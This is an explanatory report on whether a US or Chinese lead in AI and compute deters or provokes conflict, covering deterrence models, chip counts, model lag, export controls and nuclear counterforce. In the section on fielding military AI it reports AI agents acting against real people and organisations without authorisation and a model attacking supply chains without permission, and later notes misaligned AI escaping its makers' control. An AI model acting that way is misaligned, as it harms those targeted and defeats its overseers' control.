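# Deterrence and the technology gap: whether equal or unequal AI and computing power keeps the peace

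## What deterrence is, and the two claims about a technological lead

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making the act look worse than holding back. Strategists developed most of the theory during the Cold War to work out how the United States and the Soviet Union could avoid a nuclear war. Governments now apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence (AI) and to compute, the computing power that AI runs on. One common argument for large national programmes in both is that a lead keeps the peace, because a rival that knows it would lose does not start a fight. Critics expect a lead to make war more likely, because a rival that sees itself falling behind may conclude that its position will only get worse and attack while it still can.

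Each view has serious support. In *Striking First*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Mueller, Castillo and colleagues (2006) observed that a more powerful state can handle more of the threats against it through deterrence or defence. Karl Mueller, the study's lead author, later argued in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that leaders might see strong reasons to attack a rival's AI programme if they expected that falling too far behind would endanger their state. These positions are compatible, because the 2006 observation concerns how strong a state is today and the 2025 argument concerns how leaders expect relative strength to change.

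Long before AI, political scientists were arguing about whether equal power keeps the peace. According to the deterrence theorist Frank Zagare, the conventional wisdom was once that unequal power all but guaranteed war between major states, so peace required a careful balance. Then evidence accumulated that the two sides in both world wars had been roughly equal. Theorists such as Kenneth Waltz responded by also considering how much states would lose in a war. This sensible revision suggests that the distribution of power alone predicts rather little, and that a theory must also account for what a potential attacker expects to gain and lose.

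### Denial, punishment and the basic inequality

The political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence, which works on an enemy's intentions, from defence, which reduces the enemy's capability to do harm. Yamashita explains in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* that Snyder also divided deterrence into denial and punishment. Deterrence by denial makes an act unlikely to succeed, while deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation whether or not the act succeeds. A state practises denial when it hides and hardens its data centres and keeps spares, and punishment when it threatens to bomb an attacker's power stations. Snyder did not think the line between the two was perfectly sharp, and it isn't, because an army that blocks an invasion also punishes the invaders by killing some of them.

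Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, puts the attacker's decision in one line. The attacker holds back when

(chance of winning × gain from winning) − cost of fighting < value of the status quo.

Suppose a successful attack would be worth 100 to the attacker, in whatever units it uses to compare outcomes. The chance of success is 50 per cent, the expected losses from fighting are 30, and not attacking is worth 25. Attacking is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20, which is less than 25, so deterrence holds, though narrowly. The defender can widen the margin through denial or punishment. If better defences cut the chance of success to 30 per cent (denial), attacking is worth 0. If the chance stays at 50 per cent but threats raise the expected losses to 60 (punishment), attacking is worth −10.

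The attacker's expected cost depends on how likely it thinks the defender is to carry out a threat, as well as on the damage the defender could inflict. A threat to inflict 300 in damage adds only 30 to that cost if the attacker thinks the defender has a one in ten chance of carrying it out. Yamashita, following Snyder, treats credibility as the main difference between the two kinds of deterrence. Punishment threatens more damage than denial, but the attacker has less reason to believe the threat, because a defender who would suffer retaliation may hesitate to carry it out.

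The argument that a lead deters concerns the left-hand side of the inequality, since better AI might lower the rival's chance of winning or raise its losses. The argument that a lead provokes concerns the right-hand side. The value of the status quo to a rival includes the years ahead, so it might fall from 25 to 10 if the rival comes to believe that the leader will one day dictate terms. Attacking is still worth 20, so deterrence fails even though nothing has changed on the battlefield. If the same lead has also cut the rival's chance of winning to 30 per cent, attacking is worth nothing and deterrence survives. The outcome depends on which side of the inequality falls faster, and measuring today's gap is not enough to determine that.

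Nakao uses the formula to ask how a defender should divide a fixed military budget. In the model, the chance of winning depends on the relative size of the two sides' fighting forces, and the stronger side gets a disproportionate advantage. In Nakao's example, a defender with 1 unit of force has an 11 per cent chance of winning against an attacker with 2, which rises to 50 per cent if the defender has 2 units, 77 with 3 and 89 with 4. The gain from each added unit of denial grows at first and then shrinks, whereas each unit of punishment adds the same harm to the attacker. A defender with less than about 1.5 units therefore does best to spend everything on punishment, as Nakao thinks North Korea roughly does. Between about 1.5 and 2.9 units, denial alone works best. Above about 2.9 units, the defender should spend the excess on punishment.

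In Nakao's model, more force always makes war less likely. This gives only limited support to the view that a lead deters, because the model's assumptions exclude the fear of the future that the critics have in mind. Nakao assumes that the attacker's value for the status quo does not depend on what the defender builds, that the game has one round, and that the defender wants only peace. These simplifications are fair for a study of budgets.

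Denial works by making failure likely, which deters attackers only if failing hurts them. This further weakness matters particularly for AI because, as Mueller notes in the chapter for Kreps and colleagues, some ways of attacking an AI programme would leave the attacker only slightly worse off. Suppose a covert cyberattack has a 5 per cent chance of success, lowers the attacker's payoff by 1 whether or not it succeeds, and otherwise leaves the status quo in place if it fails. With the original numbers, the attempt is worth 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 25 − 1 = 27.75, which is more than the 25 from the status quo. Good defences reduce the damage from such attempts but may not deter them.

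### Compellence and assurance

Some threats aim to force an opponent to change its behaviour, rather than to keep it from starting something. The economist Thomas Schelling coined the word "compellence" for this in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He illustrates the difference with two cars. If I park across your path, you decide whether to collide, and I can wait indefinitely. If I want you to move out of my path, I have to drive at you, fast enough that only you can prevent the crash.

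Schelling drew several practical differences between deterrent and compellent threats. A compellent threat needs a deadline, because otherwise the opponent can put off complying for ever, but a deterrent threat does not. A compellent demand can also be less clear, since "go back" doesn't specify how far, as "stop where you are" does. And the side making a compellent threat must often start inflicting the harm and continue until the opponent gives way, so it must be able to tolerate that harm itself. By Schelling's reasoning, it is harder to compel a rival to shut down an AI project already under way than to deter it from attacking one's own data centres.

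Both kinds of threat need a matching assurance. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the person who stops can expect to live. Schelling thought Western strategists tended to forget this assurance. He thought forgetting it was most dangerous in the case of surprise attack, because an enemy who believes an attack is coming anyway has more reason to strike, and to strike sooner.

Technological superiority strengthens the threat but does little for the assurance, and may undermine it, because a state with a large lead has more options for using force. In 2006, Mueller and colleagues listed the United States' unprecedented military preeminence among the reasons it had become more likely to strike first, and a rival can make the same inference.

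### Preventive and preemptive attack

Mueller and colleagues distinguish two motives for striking first. A state launches a preemptive attack because it believes the other side is about to strike and would rather hit first than second. It launches a preventive attack because it expects to be weaker later and would rather fight sooner. Their standard example of preemption is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, and their examples of prevention are Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak nuclear facility in Iraq and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. International law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence and usually forbids a preventive one. Mueller and colleagues treat the two as ends of a continuum, because in both cases the attacker weighs how certain the threat is against how much it would gain by moving first.

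Public debate often confuses preemption with prevention. The Bush administration's 2002 National Security Strategy used "preemption" for strikes against threats that were nowhere near imminent. In a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage uses "preemptive war" for military action to stop another state from achieving or deploying AI that looks like an intolerable future threat. Under the definitions above, that is prevention. Most talk of "preempting" a rival's AI programme is also about prevention, because a half-built data centre may pose a threat in later years but does not signal an imminent attack, as an army massing on the border does.

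To justify preemption, a government's intelligence services have to establish that an attack is coming soon. Prevention requires them to forecast what a rival will be able to do, and will want to do, some years from now. Mueller and colleagues call this mainly a problem of prediction, and add that some of the uncertainty would remain even with better spying, because the future is not settled yet.

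### Second strikes and the security dilemma

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing a first strike. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter put this idea near the centre of nuclear planning with *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), an article in *Foreign Affairs*. On this view, deterrence depends on the forces that would survive an attack. Ten missiles on submarines that nobody can find could be a stronger deterrent than a hundred at known, unprotected bases. A state with a secure second strike can trail a rival in other respects and still deter it, and has less reason to fire early in a crisis. AI alarms some analysts because it could undermine that security. Brundage warns that a state might feel an overwhelming need to strike if it believed a rival was close to AI that could neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

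States can reach such a point without anyone wanting a war. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis argued that policies that increase one state's security tend to decrease that of others. One state arms to protect itself, its neighbour feels less safe and arms in reply, and the first state then has more reason to worry than before. Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, credits Jervis with explaining how states whose basic goals are compatible can still end up in competition and at war. Jervis thought cooperation was more likely when a state loses little by being exploited and when each side expects the other to cooperate. If leaders believe that coming second in AI would be ruinous, they are assuming that their state would lose a great deal by being exploited.

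The dilemma is also worse when states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the 2025 collection that this is hard to do with AI, because satellites can count missiles but progress in AI sits in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Brundage is somewhat more hopeful about what outsiders can see. Large clusters require conspicuous construction and a great deal of electricity, so governments can make informed estimates of a rival's computing power. It is harder to find out what the rival is using it for, since the same chips can serve a hospital, an advertising firm or an air force.

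### Compute, AGI and superintelligence

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Today's leading systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a huge number of adjustable values. To train one, developers repeatedly feed it data, measure its errors and adjust the values slightly. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, so developers with more compute can train a larger network on more data.

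It was not obvious that this would work so well. For decades, many researchers tried to write human knowledge into programs by hand. Brundage cites the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued in 2019 that general methods with enough computing power and data kept overtaking hand-crafted ones. Sutton called this the field's "bitter lesson". Developers have since added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts problems and improves using feedback on its results. More compute lets the system make more attempts at harder problems.

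Compute limits the use of AI as well as its creation. Brundage expects that states behind the leader could steal or copy advanced systems, and would then be limited mainly by how many chips they had to adapt and run them. Better training methods also get more capability out of the same hardware. A state with twice its rival's compute therefore doesn't necessarily have AI that is twice as good, or any particular military advantage.

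Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most mental tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across nearly all of them. Experts disagree on the details. Kreps treats AGI as a tool for prediction and planning that could help governments understand a crisis. Mueller's definition includes the ability to improve itself without human help, which is why enthusiasts expect explosive economic growth and transformed armed forces soon after AGI arrives. A government that sees AGI as Mueller defines it has far more to fear from a rival getting there first than one that sees it as Kreps does.

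Their 2025 forecasts were just as far apart. Kreps assumed full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, and Mueller did not expect it before the 2030s. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Mueller argued that the date leaders believe matters more for deterrence than the true date.

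## How large the gap is, and how compute becomes military power

Knowing how large a lead is, and whether it is growing or shrinking, helps in judging whether it deters or provokes. For the United States and China, the answer depends heavily on what one measures. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, but the best Chinese models are only about three months behind the best released American ones.

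### Chips and data centres

The AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Using customs records and production figures, its *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of AI compute since 2022 at 72 per cent and the Chinese share at about 10 per cent, including chips that China makes itself.

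China's share looks even smaller when chips are counted by owner. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. This count leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had by then brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China (the H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that analysts use as a unit of compute). Adding the middle estimate of 660,000 would lift the Chinese share to 7 or 8 per cent, and smuggled chips would then make up about a third of China's total. Neither count attributes to China the chips that its companies rent in other countries.

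The largest sites are American too. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for its computers. SpaceX's Colossus 2 follows with 946, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene with 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The Chinese company Huawei runs a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with about 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Horinger has 18 per cent of Colossus 2's power but only 7 per cent of its computing capacity, so Horinger's chips do about 40 per cent as much computation per unit of power as those at Colossus 2.

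Forecasts differ on how the gap will change. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. For 2028, it estimates that Nvidia will have about 11 times as much usable high-speed memory and get 9 times as much computation out of each gigabyte, which gives a ratio of 99 to 1. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of world AI compute, measured by electrical power, will rise from about 11 per cent to 15 per cent by 2031. Both forecasts could be right, because China also imports chips and because measuring by power overstates how much computing inefficient chips can do.

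A constant ratio can look like a growing gap. If one state has 70 units of compute and another has 10, and both grow 2.5-fold in a year, they end up with 175 and 25. The ratio is still seven to one, but the difference has grown from 60 units to 150. An official in Beijing who watches the difference rather than the ratio will conclude that China is falling further behind.

### The lag between models

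Most comparisons of Chinese and American models compare open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the model's adjustable values) for anyone to download, with closed models, whose weights are kept private. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the gap between them is a reasonable stand-in for the national gap. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) measured each open model's lag from the first day a public closed model had matched its score on a common index. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when the company published its weights on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grows by a day every day until the next strong open release, so any figure depends partly on the date of measurement.

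Most other estimates of the gap are longer. The table draws on Epoch AI's *Data Insights* and *Open-weight models*, and on *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Date of estimate | Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months | Epoch AI |
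| May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| December 2026 | Best Chinese open model and best public closed models | 3 months | Raschka |

Chinese models seem to be further behind in hacking than in general ability. The trend is unclear, because AISI found that the hacking lag had narrowed after being 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, while the general lag measured by Epoch AI grew from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

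The lead is smaller than one might expect from a sevenfold advantage in chips, partly because a country does not use all its chips to train its best model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that much of the world's AI compute is outside the top laboratories, so the national ratio is a poor guide to how much compute one American developer has compared with one Chinese developer. Followers can also copy methods that the leader has shown to work, or train on the outputs of the leader's models, a technique called distillation.

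Test scores may also make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are. 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models mid 2026* summarises the views of the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who was surprised that closed models had not pulled further ahead given their advantage in compute. He thinks open-model developers are very good at keeping pace on established tests, but that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores.

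The shortage of chips is easier to see when many people use a model at once. Three days after launching Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because demand exceeded its computing capacity, as Krywko reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026). Such a limit could matter more to an armed force than a small difference in test scores. If two states have equally good models but one has seven times the compute, that state can run about seven times as many copies to analyse intelligence or guard its networks.

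### From chips to a fielded force

To turn compute into military power, a state must train a capable model, adapt it for military use, and field the result in quantity, and it can fail at any of these steps.

A chip shortage can prevent AI training. Almost all AI compute comes from a single manufacturer in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, so a war there would hurt both the United States and China. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in the chip supply as the United States. Poor software can also keep developers from making full use of their chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unreliable and badly documented, and the group expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

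A well-trained model may still be of little military use. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that even AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. The AI would have to carry out specific valuable tasks more cost-effectively than other options. An air force gains little from an excellent AI mission planner if its existing software is nearly as good, or if it has too few aircraft.

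Commanders also need a system that does what they order and nothing else. AISI reported in 2026 that AI agents in a routine hacking test had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation. It also found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without permission more often than the company's earlier models did. A state that put such a system in charge of weapons could start a war by accident.

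Fielding military AI depends on factories, where China has the advantage. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025 and China's was $12.4 billion, but The Next Web (2026) reports that China installed 295,000 industrial robots in the latest reporting period, nearly nine times as many as the United States. If a new military AI needs a hundred thousand drones to carry it, China may well field it first, even with fewer chips.

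CNAS thinks AGI could shift the balance of power through five mechanisms: direct military use, faster economic growth and production, greater state influence over the information that people around the world receive, misaligned AI that escapes its makers' control, and the political effects that follow from these. A state could lose power through some of these mechanisms, for instance if it built AGI first and then lost control of it. CNAS calls its analysis informed speculation, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and gives no probabilities for the mechanisms.

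CNAS also doubts that China is in an all-out race for AGI. After analyzing Chinese policy in four ways, it concludes that the country's approach is a messy mix that is still developing. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it doesn't guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and it may never do so. A government that mainly wants useful AI in its factories and armed forces has less reason to see a three-month lag in the best model as a threat to its survival, though it might quickly change its mind if it saw an American AGI coming.

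### Why a few months can matter

AI can become a weapon fastest in hacking, because nobody has to build a factory first. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how much hacking ability can change between one generation of models and the next. AISI built a simulated company network, its hardest yet, with no deliberate weaknesses, and tested whether three OpenAI models could break in unaided. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

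The test conditions favoured the attacker. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A company network also differs greatly from a nuclear command system. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still responded to the result by saying that organisations must reassess their resilience, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

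Modest gains in a model's reliability at each step can take it from almost always failing a long task to almost always completing it. An earlier and easier AISI network required 32 steps. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time would complete all 32 in about 3 attempts out of 100. At 99 per cent it would succeed in 72, and at 99.9 per cent in 97. This is a simplification, because real models can retry a failed step. AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the network, did so in 3 of its 10 attempts.

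Shorter tasks show a steadier improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on hacking problems of graded difficulty. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent on the easy problems and from 17 to 39 per cent on the hard ones, but neither model solved any in the top tier. AISI's dramatic result therefore partly reflects the difficulty of the particular network it built. Real targets also have thresholds, though, and an attacker who gets most of the way into a network may gain nothing.

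These two generations of models were only months apart. In August 2026 OpenAI was still describing Astra as an upcoming model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released test results that month for its GLM-5.3, which beat GPT-5.6 Sol on one hacking test and came just behind it on another. If those scores are a fair guide, China's best model for hacking was about as good as GPT-5.6 Sol, which never got into AISI's network, while OpenAI was already preparing Astra, which would get in every time.

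Such an advantage may be brief. By October, Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched GPT-6 Astra in general ability in Moonshot's own tests, as Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). The leader might have a few months to exploit its rival's networks or repair its own. After that, the follower can exploit unrepaired networks just as the leader could. Trailing models are already dangerous. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. A short lead matters most where the leader can use it to do something lasting.

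### Controls on chips and on renting them

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Supporters expect this to widen the gap, because China cannot make enough good chips itself. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calls restrictions on advanced chips the best way to maximise the American compute advantage in the short term. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

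American policy has moved unevenly in this direction. Early in 2026 Washington loosened its controls on the H200 chip, and Chinese customs officials at first blocked the chips, as TIME reported. On 19 November a new American rule tightened access again. Chinese companies that could not import the best chips had been able to rent them in data centres outside China, and the rule's stated purpose is to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions in this way. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the rule, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued it.

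Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, less than 1 per cent of the capacity at Horinger, and it applies to linked data centres as a group. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

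The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except for American companies. Officials fear that buyers in these countries will pass the chips on, and trade data provide some evidence of this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with large-scale smuggling.

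In the same rule, BIS dropped a control on exporting model weights that it had never enforced. Washington is therefore concentrating on chips, where its lead is largest. After four years of controls, Chinese developers are still within months of the best public models. This doesn't show that the controls failed, since the lag might have disappeared without them. Janet Egan, who co-wrote an analysis of the looser H200 policy, told TIME that limited access to advanced chips had been the main constraint on China's AI progress.

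Export controls also affect what Beijing expects. CFR predicts that China's chip shortage will get worse as demand grows. A Chinese planner who agrees has less to gain from waiting, and so less reason to prefer the status quo to an attack. But the H200 decision might reasonably lead a planner to expect Washington to change course again.

### What outsiders can observe

Outsiders can estimate the size of large data centres fairly well. Epoch AI studies satellite images, permits and company statements, and often estimates a site's power from its visible cooling equipment. About 80 per cent of the time, these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. For Colossus 2 the range is about 680 to 1,320 megawatts, and for Horinger it is about 120 to 240. The ranges don't overlap, so Colossus 2 would still be the larger site even with errors of this size.

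Smaller data centres are easier to miss, and they can add up to a lot of power. The Federal Reserve (2026) has the same problem. It can count only verified systems, so it treats its figures for Chinese compute as a lower bound. Customs records and company accounts provide a second check by tracking chip purchases, but smuggling makes this check less reliable. The highest estimate of smuggled chips is more than five times the lowest.

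It is much harder to see what a state does with its chips, or how good its algorithms are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China is using its compute without something like the customer checks that banks carry out. A model can also exist for months before anyone outside the company can test it. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in the coming Astra model. Nobody could have learned this by comparing models already on sale. A Chinese laboratory could have an unreleased model too, in which case the published lag would overstate the American lead.

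Outsiders know least about how the gap will change, although a government considering a preventive attack needs that information most. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* recorded a 9 per cent cut in the estimate of Horinger's current compute and a 16 per cent cut in the projection for 2028. The Federal Reserve left China out of its chart of planned computing clusters to 2030 because it had too little information. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI might be neither sudden nor observable. It advises Washington to develop better ways of tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading models, and to rehearse when and how it might intervene against a Chinese programme.

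## Why nuclear deterrence does not need equality, and whether AI could undo it

China has about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States, but it also has nuclear weapons, which can make up for a great deal of weakness elsewhere. The political scientist James Fearon illustrates this with North Korea in a chapter for Kreps and colleagues. North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea and 7 per cent of that of the United States, and its economy is tiny compared with either. Before nuclear weapons existed, a state that weak would have been almost helpless against a determined major power unless another major power protected it. Now North Korea can deter an invasion on its own. The United States has thousands more warheads, but this advantage has given it no noticeable ability to make the Kim government stop its nuclear programme.

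Fearon, following Schelling, attributes this to what nuclear weapons can reach as well as how much they destroy. An army once had to defeat the opposing army before it could devastate that army's country, but a nuclear missile can destroy a city even while the army defending it is winning.

In Fearon's comparison, nuclear weapons turned crises between major powers from wrestling matches into auctions. A strong wrestler can throw a weak one even if the weak one cares more about the result. In the auction, each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a state can keep bidding after its army has lost. Suppose each side values avoiding nuclear war at 1,000. The weaker state's ruler values staying in power at 200, and the stronger state values removing that ruler at 20. The ruler should accept up to a 20 per cent risk of nuclear war, and the stronger state only 2 per cent. More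 tanks would not change either figure, although some strategists think that a state with many more warheads can accept more risk.

States make these bids by running a real risk of nuclear war, so such a war remains possible even where conquest is not. Fearon thinks the danger grows as states care more about what is at stake, and gives Berlin, Cuba, Kashmir and Taiwan as examples. Kim Jong Un fairly clearly cares more about ruling North Korea than Washington does about ending his rule, but it is much less clear which side would accept more risk over Taiwan.

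### How many weapons have to survive

A small arsenal deters only if enough of it would survive an attack. Intriligator and Brito (1984), in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, studied this condition with a mathematical model of a missile war between two states. A simplified version needs two numbers for each state. One is f, the average number of enemy missiles that each of its own missiles destroys in a first strike. The other is m, the smallest number of surviving enemy missiles that would make the strike not worth it. Fear of retaliation restrains state A when

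B's missiles − (f × A's missiles) ≥ m.

Fear of retaliation restrains B if the same condition holds with A and B exchanged. Mutual deterrence requires both conditions to hold. We assume that f is 0.5 and m is 50 for each side in every row of the table except the last.

| Situation | A's missiles | B's missiles | B's survivors if A strikes | A's survivors if B strikes | Who is deterred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
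| Equality | 200 | 200 | 100 | 100 | Both |
| A somewhat ahead | 300 | 200 | 50 | 200 | Both, just |
| A far ahead | 400 | 200 | 0 | 300 | Only B |
| Both disarm | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 | Neither |
| A's f rises to 0.9 | 200 | 200 | 20 | 100 | Only B |

Equality is unnecessary here because B can deter A with two-thirds as many missiles. If B hides its missiles so well that A's f falls to 0.01, 100 are enough to deter A even if A has 5,000. But a lopsided build-up can end mutual deterrence, and so can disarmament by both sides. In the third row, B can restore deterrence by adding 50 missiles. Such cases are why Intriligator and Brito could conclude that an arms race may lead to peace and a disarming race to war.

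The last row matters most for AI, because deterrence fails there even though neither side has built more missiles. If f rose to 0.9 for both sides, each would need 500 missiles. If the two sides' values of f multiply to 1 or more, no pair of arsenals gives mutual deterrence. The product can get that high because one missile can carry several warheads. Intriligator and Brito also found that a race in the quality of weapons can make crises less stable.

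The result about disarmament is less secure. In *Arms Races and War Initiation* (1986), Mayer objected that it depends on questionable assumptions about what deters an attack and what a nuclear war would be like. In most of Mayer's alternative models, disarming to moderate levels does not make war more likely and may make it less likely. In the simplified model, for example, if m is 5 instead of 50, both sides can safely go down to 10 missiles each. In *Mayer's Alternative to the I-B Model* (1986), Intriligator and Brito replied that the results of any theoretical model depend on its assumptions. That is true, but because nobody can measure m, a government still cannot tell how far it can safely disarm.

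Strategists still disagree about m. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence in *Foreign Affairs* and discussed it in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy describes two schools. Most academics think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. The other school sees a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, and its view has long been American policy. AI that could reduce retaliation from 300 warheads to five would matter enormously to this second school but hardly at all to the first.

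### Why an attacker needs near-certainty

Suppose a state has 100 warheads and an attack destroys each one independently with probability 0.95. The chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. If the probability rises to 0.99, the expected number of survivors falls from five to one and the chance of destroying them all rises to about 37 per cent, but the attacker still has a 63 per cent chance of facing at least one. It needs a probability of 0.999 for each warhead to have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all.

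Treating each warhead's survival as independent simplifies the calculation but is often wrong, since all the warheads on a submarine are lost if it sinks. If the 100 warheads are on five submarines and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of sinking each, the chance that none survives is 77 per cent. Other shared causes hurt the attacker, as when an early warning lets every mobile launcher leave its base at once. In an extreme case, an attack might have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 100 warheads and a 5 per cent chance of destroying none. The expected number of survivors is still five, but the attacker would face either none or 100.

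An attacker can't find out beforehand which of these cases it is in. As Fearon points out, a disarming strike depends on thousands of uncertain steps all going right, and nobody can rehearse it against the real target. Testing the parts gives only limited assurance. A weapon that works 95 per cent of the time still has a 36 per cent chance of passing 20 tests in a row. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon works more than 99 per cent of the time, an attacker would need about 300 tests without a failure. Even then, the tests wouldn't show whether the weapon was aimed at a decoy.

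AI could improve the simulations that planners use instead of tests. Fearon replies that it would be very hard to tell whether forecasts that looked better were more accurate. Lalwani imagines telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president might doubt it, and might hesitate to attack even if convinced. This is a good argument about cautious leaders in peacetime, but it is less reassuring about a leader who already expects to be attacked and is comparing a risky first strike with something worse.

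### Finding hidden forces

The most developed case that arsenals are becoming vulnerable predates today's AI. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that technology is improving counterforce, or attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces. In 1985, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo. They put the chance at about 90 per cent when they wrote. At that rate, firing one warhead at each of 200 silos would leave about 20 intact. If the shots were independent, two at each would leave about two, and three at each would give an 82 per cent chance that none survived.

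This argument is strong for missiles in silos, but a state that sees the attack coming can launch them before the warheads arrive, and nuclear states also hide weapons on submarines and trucks. Lieber and Press think hiding is getting harder too, as radar satellites, drones and ground sensors improve and computers process their data faster. They expect powerful states to keep their forces secure while weaker states with small arsenals struggle to do so. If they are right, North Korea, Fearon's main example, should worry sooner than China or Russia.

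Submarines are the hardest to find because they stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar hardly works through seawater, so searchers rely mostly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. AI might help searchers by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite images of wakes. An attacker would still have to locate every submarine at once, because just one could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

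Lieber and Press note that at times during the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic. American submarines have direct access to two oceans. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical basis for thinking American submarines vulnerable. Both claims can be true, because a method that finds one navy's submarines may fail against another's.

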